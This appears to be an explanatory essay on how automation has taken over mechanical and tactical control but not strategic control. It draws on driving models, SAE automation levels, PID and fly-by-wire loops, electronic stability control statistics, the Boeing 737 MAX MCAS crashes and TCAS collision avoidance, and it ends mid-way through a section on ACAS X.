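# Mechanical, tactical and strategic control: which levels of human control automation has taken over, and which it has not

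## The three levels and how they differ from degrees of automation

Researchers in several fields sort the decisions involved in running a system, whether an aircraft, a camera, a car or a company, into three levels of control. Mechanical control means keeping a physical quantity at a set value, such as an aircraft's attitude (its angle to the horizon) or the distance at which a lens focuses. Tactical control means choosing the means to a given end in the present situation, such as deciding when to change lanes. Strategic control means deciding which ends to pursue, how to weigh them, and when to change or abandon them.

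Machines have taken over these levels unevenly. Autopilots hold an airliner's altitude and heading more steadily than pilots do, while airlines and their passengers still choose where the aircraft goes. It is hard to test the common conclusion from such cases, that automation succeeds at the lower levels and fails at the higher ones. The answer depends on where the lines between the levels fall, and people easily confuse the level of a decision with the degree of automation, which is how much of that decision a machine makes, from offering advice to acting alone. For example, a machine may fully control a trivial adjustment but only advise on a major decision.

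### What each level decides

| Level of control | Input | Decision | Usual time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Measurements of a physical quantity | How far to move a control so that the quantity returns to its set value | Fractions of a second |
| Tactical | The present situation: traffic, terrain, faults, light | Which means will serve an end that someone has already set | Seconds to minutes |
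| Strategic | Needs, values, resources, and news that changes them | Which ends to pursue, how to weigh them, when to drop them | Usually hours to years |

At the mechanical level, nerves and muscles limit how quickly a person can respond. According to Markkula (2014), most models of routine driving have the driver adjusting the wheel and pedals continuously with a delay of about 0.2 seconds. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, puts the human lag nearer half a second. Both delays are long compared with that of a flight computer, which she says can correct an anomaly in microseconds.

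US Airways Flight 1549 hit birds over New York in January 2009, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. The flight required decisions at all three levels. At the mechanical level, the pilots or the autopilot had to hold heading, altitude and airspeed, and then, without engines, a steady glide. The Airbus A320's fly-by-wire system (computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces) responds to a complete engine failure by trimming the plane, computing the best glide speed and adjusting the pitch. Cummings notes that pilots find this difficult to keep up by hand. Tactical decisions included which procedure to follow. Pilots cannot memorise every procedure, so when a warning comes on they look up the right one in a manual, which takes some interpretation because the same sound can signal several different faults.

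The strategic decisions seemed settled before take-off. The flight was to carry its passengers to Charlotte safely, on time and without wasting fuel. When the engines failed, the captain gave up the destination and, soon after, the aircraft. Cummings treats his choice of the river over a nearby airport as a single act of reasoning from experience, but by the definitions above it had two parts. Judging which runway or stretch of water the glide could reach was tactical. Accepting the near-certain loss of the airliner for a better chance of saving everyone aboard was strategic, because it ranked one goal above another. He did all this within a few minutes. Strategic decisions are usually slow, but speed does not define them, so the last column of the table gives only what is typical.

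Taking a photograph can be divided into the same three levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) describes how a phone camera sets its own aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the user frames the picture, picks a mode such as portrait or panorama, and sets the flash or leaves it on automatic. The mechanical level is moving the lens to a given distance and cancelling the shake. The tactical level is deciding what to focus on and whether the scene needs flash. The strategic level is deciding whether to take a picture at all, of whom and why.

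Shneiderman mentions a failure that shows where the mechanical level ends. Autofocus sometimes settles on a nearby bush instead of the person just behind it. The mechanical control has worked, because the lens moved where the software sent it and the bush is sharp. The mistake is in the choice of subject, which is tactical, and the user corrects it at that level by touching the person's face on the screen.

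### Where the division comes from

An influential early version of the three levels comes from management. In 1965 Robert Anthony, an accounting professor at Harvard Business School, divided the running of an organisation into strategic planning (deciding its objectives and the resources and policies for reaching them), management control (making sure managers obtain and use those resources effectively) and operational control (making sure specific tasks get done).

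John Michon, a Dutch psychologist, applied a similar division to driving. Schaap (2012), in the doctoral thesis *Driving Behaviour in Unexpected Situations*, dates his model to 1971 and a later statement of it to 1985. In her account, the driver at the strategic level chooses a destination, arrival time, mode of transport and route, and sets broader goals for the trip, such as hurrying or enjoying the ride. At the tactical level, the driver turns, overtakes and keeps a suitable distance from other cars. At the operational level, the driver steers and works the clutch.

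Decisions at the higher levels of this hierarchy normally guide those at the lower levels. The route determines the lane, and the lane determines the angle of the steering wheel. Schaap expects the lower levels to influence the higher ones as well when something goes wrong, though she found little research on this. A driver who meets a roadblock has to choose a new route, and a driver who loses grip on a slippery road briefly sets aside every other aim to regain it.

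Salvucci's *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* uses Michon's hierarchy to build a computer model of highway driving. One component steers, accelerates and brakes, which corresponds to Michon's operational level. Two others correspond to his tactical level; one keeps track of the surrounding traffic and the other decides on manoeuvres such as lane changes. The model reproduces how people keep their lane, take curves and change lanes without any component for planning the trip, which suggests that the lower levels can run for a while on goals that someone has set beforehand. Michon's own work also led to design, and his *Selected Writings* describes a European project on electronic co-drivers, completed in 1992, as a forerunner of later efforts at "smart cars".

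The number of levels varies between models. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a two-level model, with an inner loop for controlling the vehicle and an outer loop for the reasons behind the trip. Tanida and Pöppel distinguish five levels by how far ahead the driver anticipates, from the whole journey, through a window of a few seconds, down to the coordination of eye and hand.

The levels are not ranked by difficulty either. Schaap reproduces a chart in which Hale, Stoop and Hommels crossed Michon's levels with a well-known scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished skill (practised action that needs no conscious thought), rules (picking a known routine) and knowledge (reasoning through each step). Every combination occurs. A commuter follows the daily route out of habit, though Michon would call this strategic, while a novice on a first lesson has to think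 hard about operational tasks. So if machines turn out to do badly at the strategic level, difficulty in general will not explain it, because some strategic decisions are easy and some mechanical tasks are very hard to learn.

The names mechanical, tactical and strategic are a variant of these schemes and have no canonical source of their own. "Mechanical" is less ambiguous than "operational", which means the lowest level in Anthony's and Michon's schemes but the middle one in military usage. The military's operational level covers campaigns, which link individual battles (tactics) to the aims of the war (strategy). Readers of work on both cars and weapons can easily confuse the two meanings.

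### What the driving standard covers

Michon's division also underlies *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The standard, known as J3016, defines automation levels such as "Level 2" and "Level 4". It also defines a "dynamic driving task" with six subtasks. Steering and controlling speed are operational. Planning manoeuvres, and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn or signals, are tactical. Watching the road and responding to what appears on it are both operational and tactical. The task excludes strategic functions, such as deciding whether, when and where to travel.

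Unlike levels of control, the standard's numbered levels, from 0 to 5, describe how a person and a system divide the driving task. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole task while engaged, including the tactical part. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the fallback, meaning what happens, and who acts, when the system fails or leaves its operating domain (the conditions it was designed for). A Level 3 system may call on a person to take over, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the limits on the operating domain, so the car can go anywhere a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

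SAE Level 5, "full driving automation", covers the mechanical and tactical levels of control, but a Level 5 car still goes where someone sends it. SAE International excludes strategic decisions from its levels by definition, so no car's level would rise even if machines became very good at choosing destinations. The SAE levels are therefore not evidence that automation stops short of strategy. SAE International regards strategic decisions as the user's to make even when software does part of the work, as with route navigation. For fleets of driverless taxis or delivery vehicles, it allows that software may handle timing, routes and even the selection of destinations, in line with purposes that the fleet's dispatcher defines.

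Route choice falls at a different level in the driving literature than under the definition by ends and means. Schaap and SAE International both class it as strategic, but a driver who has fixed the destination and wants the quickest way there is choosing a means, which makes the choice tactical. In *The analysis of driving behaviour*, Griep and Oppe put destination and means of transport at one level and route at the next, followed by manoeuvres and the operation of the vehicle.

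Navigation software has recommended routes for years. If route choice is strategic, automation reached the highest level long ago, and the common claim that it has not is false. If route choice is tactical, navigation software is not a counterexample to the claim. The division by ends and means is better for testing the claim because it depends on whether a machine chose the goal, whereas the driving models sort decisions partly by how far in advance people make them.

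There is a similar but smaller doubt about which level following distance belongs to. Schaap lists keeping a suitable distance as tactical, while SAE International treats adaptive cruise control, which maintains a gap to the car ahead, as automation of the innermost loop of driving. Both can be right, because choosing the gap is a tactical task and holding it is a mechanical one.

### Degrees of automation

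The best-known scale for the degree of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of how people control underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance. Their main interest was supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person sets targets and monitors a machine that does the acting. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or it isn't, and never meant the scale as guidance for designers. In paraphrase, and in the version that Cummings prints, its ten steps are:

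1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether it reports.
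10. It makes and carries out every decision without regard to the person.

The largest change comes between steps 5 and 6. If the person is asleep or distracted, the machine does not act at step 5 but does at step 6. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

A single number for the degree of automation is often too coarse, because a machine can do much of one part of a task and nothing of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the degree of automation separately for each stage, and Cummings notes that the same ten steps apply to all four. A lane-departure warning, for instance, gathers the information and does most of the analysis, but leaves the driver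 to select an action and steer. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, partly because automation changes the work that remains for people as well as removing some of it.

The four stages are independent of the levels of control, though the two are easy to confuse because both run from something simple to something that sounds like a decision. Schaap describes a model by the Dutch psychologist Jan Theeuwes that crosses Michon's levels with stages of perception, processing and action, and she points out that every stage occurs at every level. Steadying a lens involves gathering information (the camera measures the shake), analysis, selection and action within a fraction of a second, and choosing a career involves the same four stages over months.

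Shneiderman's example of a phone camera can be placed on both scales. The step numbers below are judgements, and another reader might set some of them one step higher or lower.

| Decision | Level of control | Step on the ten-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the lens to the chosen distance | Mechanical | 7: the camera acts, and the screen shows the result |
| Whether to fire the flash, set to automatic | Tactical | 7: the camera acts, and the user sees the flash |
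| Whether to fire the flash, set by hand | Tactical | 1: the user decides |
| Whom to photograph, and why | Strategic | 1: the user decides |

Switching the flash setting from manual to automatic raises the degree of automation by several steps but does not change the level of control. The ten-step scale applies to each of the camera's decisions separately, not to the camera as a whole.

### Whether more automation means less human control

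Sheridan and Verplank's scale suggests that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects to this idea, though he admits that he had repeated it in his own textbooks. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both.

His simplest example is the thermostat. A resident sees the room temperature and the current setting, changes the setting, hears the heating come on and watches the temperature rise. The thermostat then maintains the new setting without further attention. A person tending a stove by hand makes far more decisions but controls the temperature less well. The phone camera also combines high automation with high control, since the user sees a continuous preview of the picture and can override the focus with a touch.

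Shneiderman works through all four combinations of low and high automation and human control for hospital pain-relief devices. A plain morphine drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation and little control for the patient. A pump that sets doses from body sensors adds automation but gives the patient no control, and its sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger gives the patient control within limits that prevent an overdose, typically a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses. He favours a design that keeps the trigger, adds software that fits the dose to the patient and the disease, and has a hospital control centre monitoring hundreds of pumps.

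He also criticises the SAE levels as one-dimensional, which is only partly fair. SAE International describes its levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they name different divisions of labour without ranking them. But public discussion tends to treat Level 5 as the top of a scale.

Much of the disagreement goes away when the question is about a single decision. A thermostat makes every decision about when the furnace starts and stops, and the resident makes none, which is what Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures. Shneiderman measures control over the result the person cares about. Residents want to control the temperature, so they lose nothing they wanted by giving up the furnace switch. The machine has taken over a mechanical decision, and the person still sets the target. A thermostat that learns the household's schedule and changes the target by itself is a harder case,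 because someone has to decide how much comfort to trade for lower energy use, and it is no longer obvious who does.

So automation and human control can rise together, but only if the person knows what the machine is doing and can change it. Shneiderman gives MCAS, a flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, as an example of excessive automation. Boeing left it out of the user manual, and pilots had no training in how to override it. He concedes that nobody has objective measures for his framework's two axes and lists developing them as future work, so for now a device's place on his chart is a matter of opinion.

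How much control people have also depends on the time span considered. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the crew has almost no part in the computers' moment-to-moment corrections. Over a few minutes, the pilots have a large share of the control because they select procedures, altitudes and headings. Over the whole flight, they and the airline have nearly all of it because they set the destination and can abandon it.

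People can control very fast devices only over longer spans of time. Shneiderman gives airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as cases where a person has no time to intervene, and concludes that they need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Engineers control an airbag years before a crash, when they decide how hard an impact should set it off.

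## Mechanical control: feedback loops in aircraft, cameras and cars

Most automatic control at the mechanical level uses a feedback loop, which repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In a car's cruise control, a sensor measures the car's speed, and the controller subtracts this from the speed the driver has set. The controller converts the difference, called the error, into a throttle command, and the car speeds up or slows down. The loop repeats many times a second. The controller needs no information about what caused the error, because opening the throttle compensates whether a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer slowed the car.

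### The PID formula

The commonest rule for turning an error into a command is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID:

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

Here e is the error, u is the command, and P, I and D are fixed numbers, called gains, that an engineer tunes for each machine.

The proportional term pushes harder the larger the error is. On its own, it usually leaves some error. Suppose a car needs 20 percentage points of extra throttle to hold its speed on a hill, and the gain P is 5 points per km/h. The extra throttle exists only while there is an error, so the car settles 4 km/h below the set speed. Doubling P halves the shortfall, but if there is any delay in the loop, a high gain makes the car's speed overshoot the target and oscillate around it.

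The integral term removes the shortfall by adding up the error over time. While the car is too slow, the sum grows and the throttle opens further. When the error reaches zero, the sum stops growing, and by then it supplies the 20 points by itself. If the loop cannot remove the error, because the engine is already at full power or the sensor is wrong, the sum keeps growing. Engineers call this problem windup, and they normally limit it by capping the term.

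The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the car is approaching its set speed quickly, this term eases the throttle before the car reaches that speed, which reduces overshoot. It also magnifies noise, since a jittery measurement has a large rate of change, so many controllers use little or none of it.

### How delay limits control

Cruise control is easy because a car that nobody corrects settles at a somewhat different speed. In an unstable system, such as a broom balanced on a palm, a small deviation produces forces that enlarge it. If the controller takes too long to respond, such a system can be impossible to control.

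Let x be the deviation and a the rate at which it grows when nothing corrects it. A proportional controller with gain k acts on a measurement that is T seconds old:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

The gain k has to be larger than a, or the correction is weaker than the growth. The delay also sets an upper limit on k. The controller responds to the deviation as it was T seconds ago, so too strong a correction continues after the deviation has gone and pushes the system to the other side, in swings that keep growing. A longer delay lowers the upper limit. This limit falls to a when a × T reaches 1, so proportional control can stabilise the system only if a × T is below 1.

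If an airframe's deviation doubles every 0.2 seconds, its growth rate is ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 per second, so the delay in the feedback loop has to stay under about 0.29 seconds.

| Controller | Delay T (seconds) | a × T | Gains that stabilise the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.5 to about 76 |
| Person with the delay found in most models of routine driving | 0.2 | 0.69 | 3.5 to about 5.8 |
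| Pilot with a slightly longer delay | 0.3 | 1.04 | None |
| Pilot with the half-second lag that Cummings gives | 0.5 | 1.73 | None |

The range of workable gains matters as much as the limit. A person with a 0.2-second delay could in principle fly this aircraft, but would have to keep the strength of every correction within a narrow range throughout the flight. The computer can keep the aircraft under control even if its gain is wrong by a factor of ten.

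The limit of 1 applies only to proportional control. With a derivative term, which acts on where the deviation is heading, the limit in this model rises to almost 2. A skilled pilot anticipates in this way, so the 0.3-second pilot would not necessarily fail. The model also omits things that make the real task harder, such as the time the control surfaces take to move and the way an aircraft's motions affect each other.

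### Fly-by-wire

Designers sometimes choose an unstable airframe to reduce drag and make the aircraft more agile. In a conventional aircraft, the centre of gravity is far enough forward that a gust which lifts the nose also produces a force that lowers it again. The tail usually has to push downwards to keep the aircraft balanced, which adds drag, and the restoring force makes the aircraft slower to turn. The F-16 fighter, first flown in 1974, gives up some stability for agility. The X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that Grumman built and NASA flew in the 1980s, was much less stable. No pilot could have flown it without its computers, which adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second.

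In an older aircraft, cables or hydraulic lines connect the stick to the control surfaces, so the pilot's hand sets the angle of the elevator (the hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose). With fly-by-wire, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which treat it as a target for the aircraft's motion, such as a rate of pitch. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the actual motion, and the computers move the surfaces until the two match. On an Airbus A320 in normal flight, when the stick is centred, the computers hold the present flight path through gusts without further input from the pilot. They also limit the pilot's commands to prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

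The pilot of an unstable aircraft cannot take over these corrections from the computers, because the aircraft has no manual mode. The X-29 therefore carried three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, so that it could keep flying if one failed.

### Autofocus

A lens can focus sharply at only one distance at a time, so an autofocus system has to find the lens position that makes a chosen part of the picture sharp. Cameras do this by contrast detection, phase detection or both.

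Contrast detection measures sharpness in the image itself. Neighbouring pixels differ more in brightness across a sharp edge than across a blurred one. The camera moves the lens a small step, measures again, and reverses direction if contrast has fallen. One measurement is not enough to determine the direction or size of the focus error, and the camera can identify the peak only by going past it and coming back, which causes the brief hunting visible on the screen of a cheap camera.

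Phase detection measures the direction of a focus error and its approximate size. Light passing through the left and right sides of the lens forms two images of the same detail, which coincide when the detail is in focus. They separate one way if the lens is focused too near and the other way if it is focused too far. The camera measures the separation by sliding one signal along the other until they match, and can then drive the lens in one large movement followed by a small correction. Older reflex cameras had a separate sensor for this, while phones and mirrorless cameras use pixels on the main sensor that receive light from only one side of the lens. Like contrast detection, phase detection needs some detail, so it fails on a blank wall, and a repeating pattern such as a fence can produce a false match.

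In Shneiderman's example of the bush in front of the person, contrast peaks at two lens settings, one for the distance of the bush and one for the distance of the person. Measuring contrast cannot determine which peak is the intended one, and better optics would not change that. The target has to come from outside the loop, either from the user or from face-detection software that selects the region to focus on. That software makes errors of its own, quite different from those of the lens motor. Choosing what to photograph is even further removed from what the loop measures.

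### Electronic stability control

In a car with electronic stability control, the driver sets the target with the steering wheel. The system measures the steering angle and the speed and calculates how fast the car should be turning. At moderate speeds, the expected turn rate is roughly the speed times the angle of the front wheels, divided by the distance between the axles. A car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned 3 degrees, should turn at about 11 degrees per second. A gyroscope measures how fast the car is actually turning.

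If the car is turning faster than it should, the rear is sliding out and the car is starting to spin. The system brakes the outer front wheel, which pulls the nose back towards the outside of the bend. If the car is turning too slowly, the front tyres have lost grip and the car is running straight on, so the system brakes the inner rear wheel to pull it into the bend. It may also cut engine power. The system is quick, and it can brake a single wheel, which the driver cannot do because the brake pedal works on all four together.

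Drivers do not handle skids especially well. In *Driver behavior models for evaluating automotive active safety*, Markkula (2015) tested truck drivers in a moving simulator with a slippery road and an unexpected obstacle. They mostly steered to stop the truck rotating, a simple strategy that he considers suboptimal. He then fitted mathematical models to their steering and ran the best one with and without stability control. In severe skids, stability control reduced the largest angle between the truck's heading and its direction of travel by an average of 73%. It made almost no difference when the simulated driver was already coping without it.

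Simulated skids are weaker evidence than crashes, and there is a good deal of crash data for cars. Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, used US records of fatal crashes from 1994 to 2011. He studied 59 car models and 54 pickup, SUV and van models that had gained stability control, and compared up to three model years before the change with up to three after it. To account for how much people drove the vehicles, he compared the crashes that stability control might prevent with a control group of crashes that it could hardly affect, mostly collisions in which the driver was not at fault or the vehicle was nearly stationary.

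Cars without the system had 353 fatal crashes that began with a rollover and 1,437 control crashes. Cars with it had 98 and 986. The ratio of rollovers to control crashes fell from 0.246 to 0.099, a reduction of about 60%. For this comparison Kahane left out models that had gained rollover airbags at the same time, because including them would have exaggerated the reduction.

| Type of fatal crash | Reduction, cars (95% interval) | Reduction, pickups, SUVs and vans (95% interval) |
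|---|---|---|
| Begins with a rollover | 60% (49 to 68) | 74% (68 to 79) |
| Other single-vehicle, excluding pedestrians and cyclists | 31% (22 to 39) | 45% (39 to 51) |
| Multi-vehicle, driver at fault | 16% (4 to 26) | 16% (8 to 24) |

Kahane found no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The combined estimate was an increase of 4.7%, well within chance. The result is a useful check on the method, because these collisions should also have fallen if the newer vehicles had simply had more careful owners. It also fits how the system works, since in most such crashes the driver had not lost control before the impact. The car was going where the driver had steered it, so the loop had no error to correct.

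A later study by the US road safety agency, *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025), also covers less serious crashes. It compared 122 vehicle models before and after the switch to stability control, using a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015. Among vehicles in these crashes, about 1.2% of those without stability control had a single-vehicle rollover, compared with 0.5% of those with it. After adjustment for travel speed and vehicle type, the risk was 47.7% lower with stability control (95% interval 16.1% to 67.3%). Webb also states that the odds were 51.6% lower, but the odds ratio was 0.516, which makes them 48.4% lower.

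That interval is wide, and Webb had to leave out about half of the vehicles because police had recorded no travel speed for them. The comparison is also only with other police-reported crashes, so the estimate is a little low if stability control prevents some of those too. In both studies the vehicles with the system are newer, and differences between drivers of newer and older vehicles may still affect the figures. Still, studies with different data and methods agree fairly well. IIHS, the insurance industry's research institute, estimates in *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* that the system reduces fatal single-vehicle crashes by about half and fatal multiple-vehicle crashes by 20%.

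National death rates responded more slowly. *The Effect of ESC on Passenger Vehicle Rollover Fatality Trends* (Sivinski, 2014) found no significant fall in rollover deaths relative to other traffic deaths, though there was an obvious decline among newer vehicles. The United States has required electronic stability control (ESC) on all new light vehicles since the 2012 model year, but people keep cars for a long time. In 2014, ESC had been standard or optional on only 47% of registered vehicles, according to IIHS, which expected that share to reach 95% in 2032.

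All of these systems control a few quantities that a sensor can measure easily and often, and they depend on those measurements being right. The everyday handling of objects doesn't involve just a few such quantities, and robots have had much less success with it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow as the aircraft nears a stall. MCAS, a flight-control function that Boeing left out of the MAX's manual, had the limited purpose of restoring the required feel. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

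MCAS was a simple feedback loop. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle exceeded a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser. When the angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right one because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, includes a second-by-second log of the flight. At one point the left sensor recorded 18 degrees nose-up and the right one 3 degrees nose-down. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display a warning when the sensors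 disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen.

As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and messages appeared about conflicting speed and altitude readings. Just under two minutes later, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew extended the flaps and later retracted them again. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down 21 times, and the captain repeatedly moved it back with the electric trim switches on his control wheel.

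The captain's corrections were part of the reason MCAS kept activating. Using the trim switches reset it, and if the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, it acted again. Boeing had assumed that a pilot who trimmed would return the aircraft fully to balance. Each command also moved the stabiliser a set amount from its current position, with no limit on the total. MCAS behaved much like an integral term without a ceiling, responding to an error that no movement of the aircraft could remove.

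The captain then gave control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts. Within a minute the trim indicator went from 5.4 units to 0.3, close to fully nose-down, and he was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force. US certification rules allow at most 75 pounds, with both hands and only briefly. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

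MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it. The flaps were up, the pilots were flying by hand and the measured angle of attack was above the threshold, so the software trimmed the nose down. It could not detect that the measured angle was false because it did not use the other sensor's reading.

### What Boeing expected of the pilots

Boeing considered an unwanted MCAS activation in its safety analysis and rated the hazard "major", the level below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". At that level, the rules did not require the detailed fault analyses that might have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. The rating depended on an assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, pull back on the column and then trim away the remaining force. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, though MCAS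 could move it 2.5 degrees at low speed. The tests did not reproduce a failed sensor or the other warnings it sets off. Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and decided they were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would trim each one out.

The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds the first time. On earlier 737s, this also stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing had disabled that protection while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to push the nose down when a pilot is pulling it up. So a pilot's natural reaction no longer stopped the stabiliser.

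Switches beside the throttles would have stopped it by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight used them and landed safely, though they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. Their captain's written report did not mention that they had used the switches or that the control column had been shaking. The crew of Flight 610 did not know about MCAS. They were busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed and never recognised that they had a stabiliser problem. KNKT also criticises the crew's teamwork and the first officer's handling of the aircraft, which his training records had already noted as a problem.

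After the crash the FAA ordered crews to use the switches if the same symptoms appeared. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its crew did use the switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators named repeated MCAS inputs, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading, as the probable cause. The American and French accident agencies published separate comments, which Flightradar24 calls highly unusual, arguing that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The crew knew about the override, but to save the aircraft they also needed the time and physical strength to fly it without the motor.

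### Redundant sensors, limited authority and an override

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, changed several parts of the loop. The software now compares both sensors and stops MCAS from using their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On Flight 610 the difference was nearly four times that and already existed during the take-off run, so with the new software MCAS would never have activated.

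With two sensors, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it can only switch the function off. That is acceptable for MCAS, because the FAA found in tests that the MAX meets the rules on stall behaviour without it. An unstable fighter needs continuous stabilisation, so its designers use three or four sensors or computers, and the majority outvotes the faulty one. Voting fails when the same cause affects several sensors together, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

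The redesign also limits MCAS's authority, which is how far it can move the stabiliser. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. It must also stop while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone, which Boeing describes as a maximum limit. In principle, a loop with less authority can also do less when its measurement is right, but MCAS needed only enough authority to restore the feel of the column.

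An override of this kind requires much less of the crew than the cutoff switches did. To use the switches, pilots had to work out that the stabiliser was the problem while other alarms pointed to different problems. But both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column at once, before they had any idea of the cause. The FAA now requires that safety after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight computers and shuts down a false trim command from either.

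Neither measure is sufficient alone. If the same workshop mistake misaligned both sensors by the same angle, their false readings would match and MCAS would act on them. But it would do so only once, and the pilots would still have enough control to raise the nose.

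## Tactical decisions under fixed rules: collision avoidance, emergency landing and missile defence

Tactical decisions are easiest to automate when someone has fixed the goal beforehand, few actions are available, and a handful of measurements can describe the situation. Avoiding another aircraft in flight comes close to meeting these conditions, with choices such as climbing, descending or carrying on.

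### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, as a last resort if air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. About once a second, it sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each transponder replies with its aircraft's altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance to that aircraft from the delay of the reply. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

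TCAS relies mainly on the time left until two aircraft are closest, which it estimates by dividing their range by their closing speed. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds. If one is overtaking the other at a relative speed of 100 knots, they have 216 seconds from the same distance. Any fixed alarm distance would be too short for the first pair or needlessly long for the second. In 1956, John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed using time instead, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL.

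Dividing distance by closing speed gives a misleading answer when two aircraft are close together and closing slowly. Aircraft half a mile apart and closing at 20 knots would meet in 90 seconds, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore uses a minimum distance instead at low closing speeds. It also runs a similar test on altitude. According to FAA training slides, it tells pilots to manoeuvre only if the aircraft meet both the horizontal and the vertical test.

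Pilots normally get a traffic advisory first, which helps them look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. At cruising altitude this usually comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach. The computer chooses a direction by projecting both flight paths and comparing the vertical gap that a climb would produce with the gap from a descent. The target gap is 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

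FAA safety studies estimated that TCAS cuts near mid-air collisions by more than 90%. It also causes a few, because the other aircraft may report a wrong altitude or manoeuvre unexpectedly, or pilots may not respond as its logic assumes. Collision avoidance prototypes from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms around busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them.

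### ACAS X and the cost of a false alarm

Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand over many years. By 2010, the reasons for some of them had been forgotten, which made the system hard to change safely (Kochenderfer, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, 2010). Its successor, ACAS X, came out of work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere. Engineers specify how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the rules.

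The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For two aircraft, the state is mainly their vertical separation, their two vertical speeds, the time left before they are horizontally close, and any advisory already in force. Engineers give a collision a very high cost and an advisory a small one. The computer then finds the action of least expected cost by dynamic programming, which means working backwards from the end:

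J_t(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J_(t−1)(s′) ]

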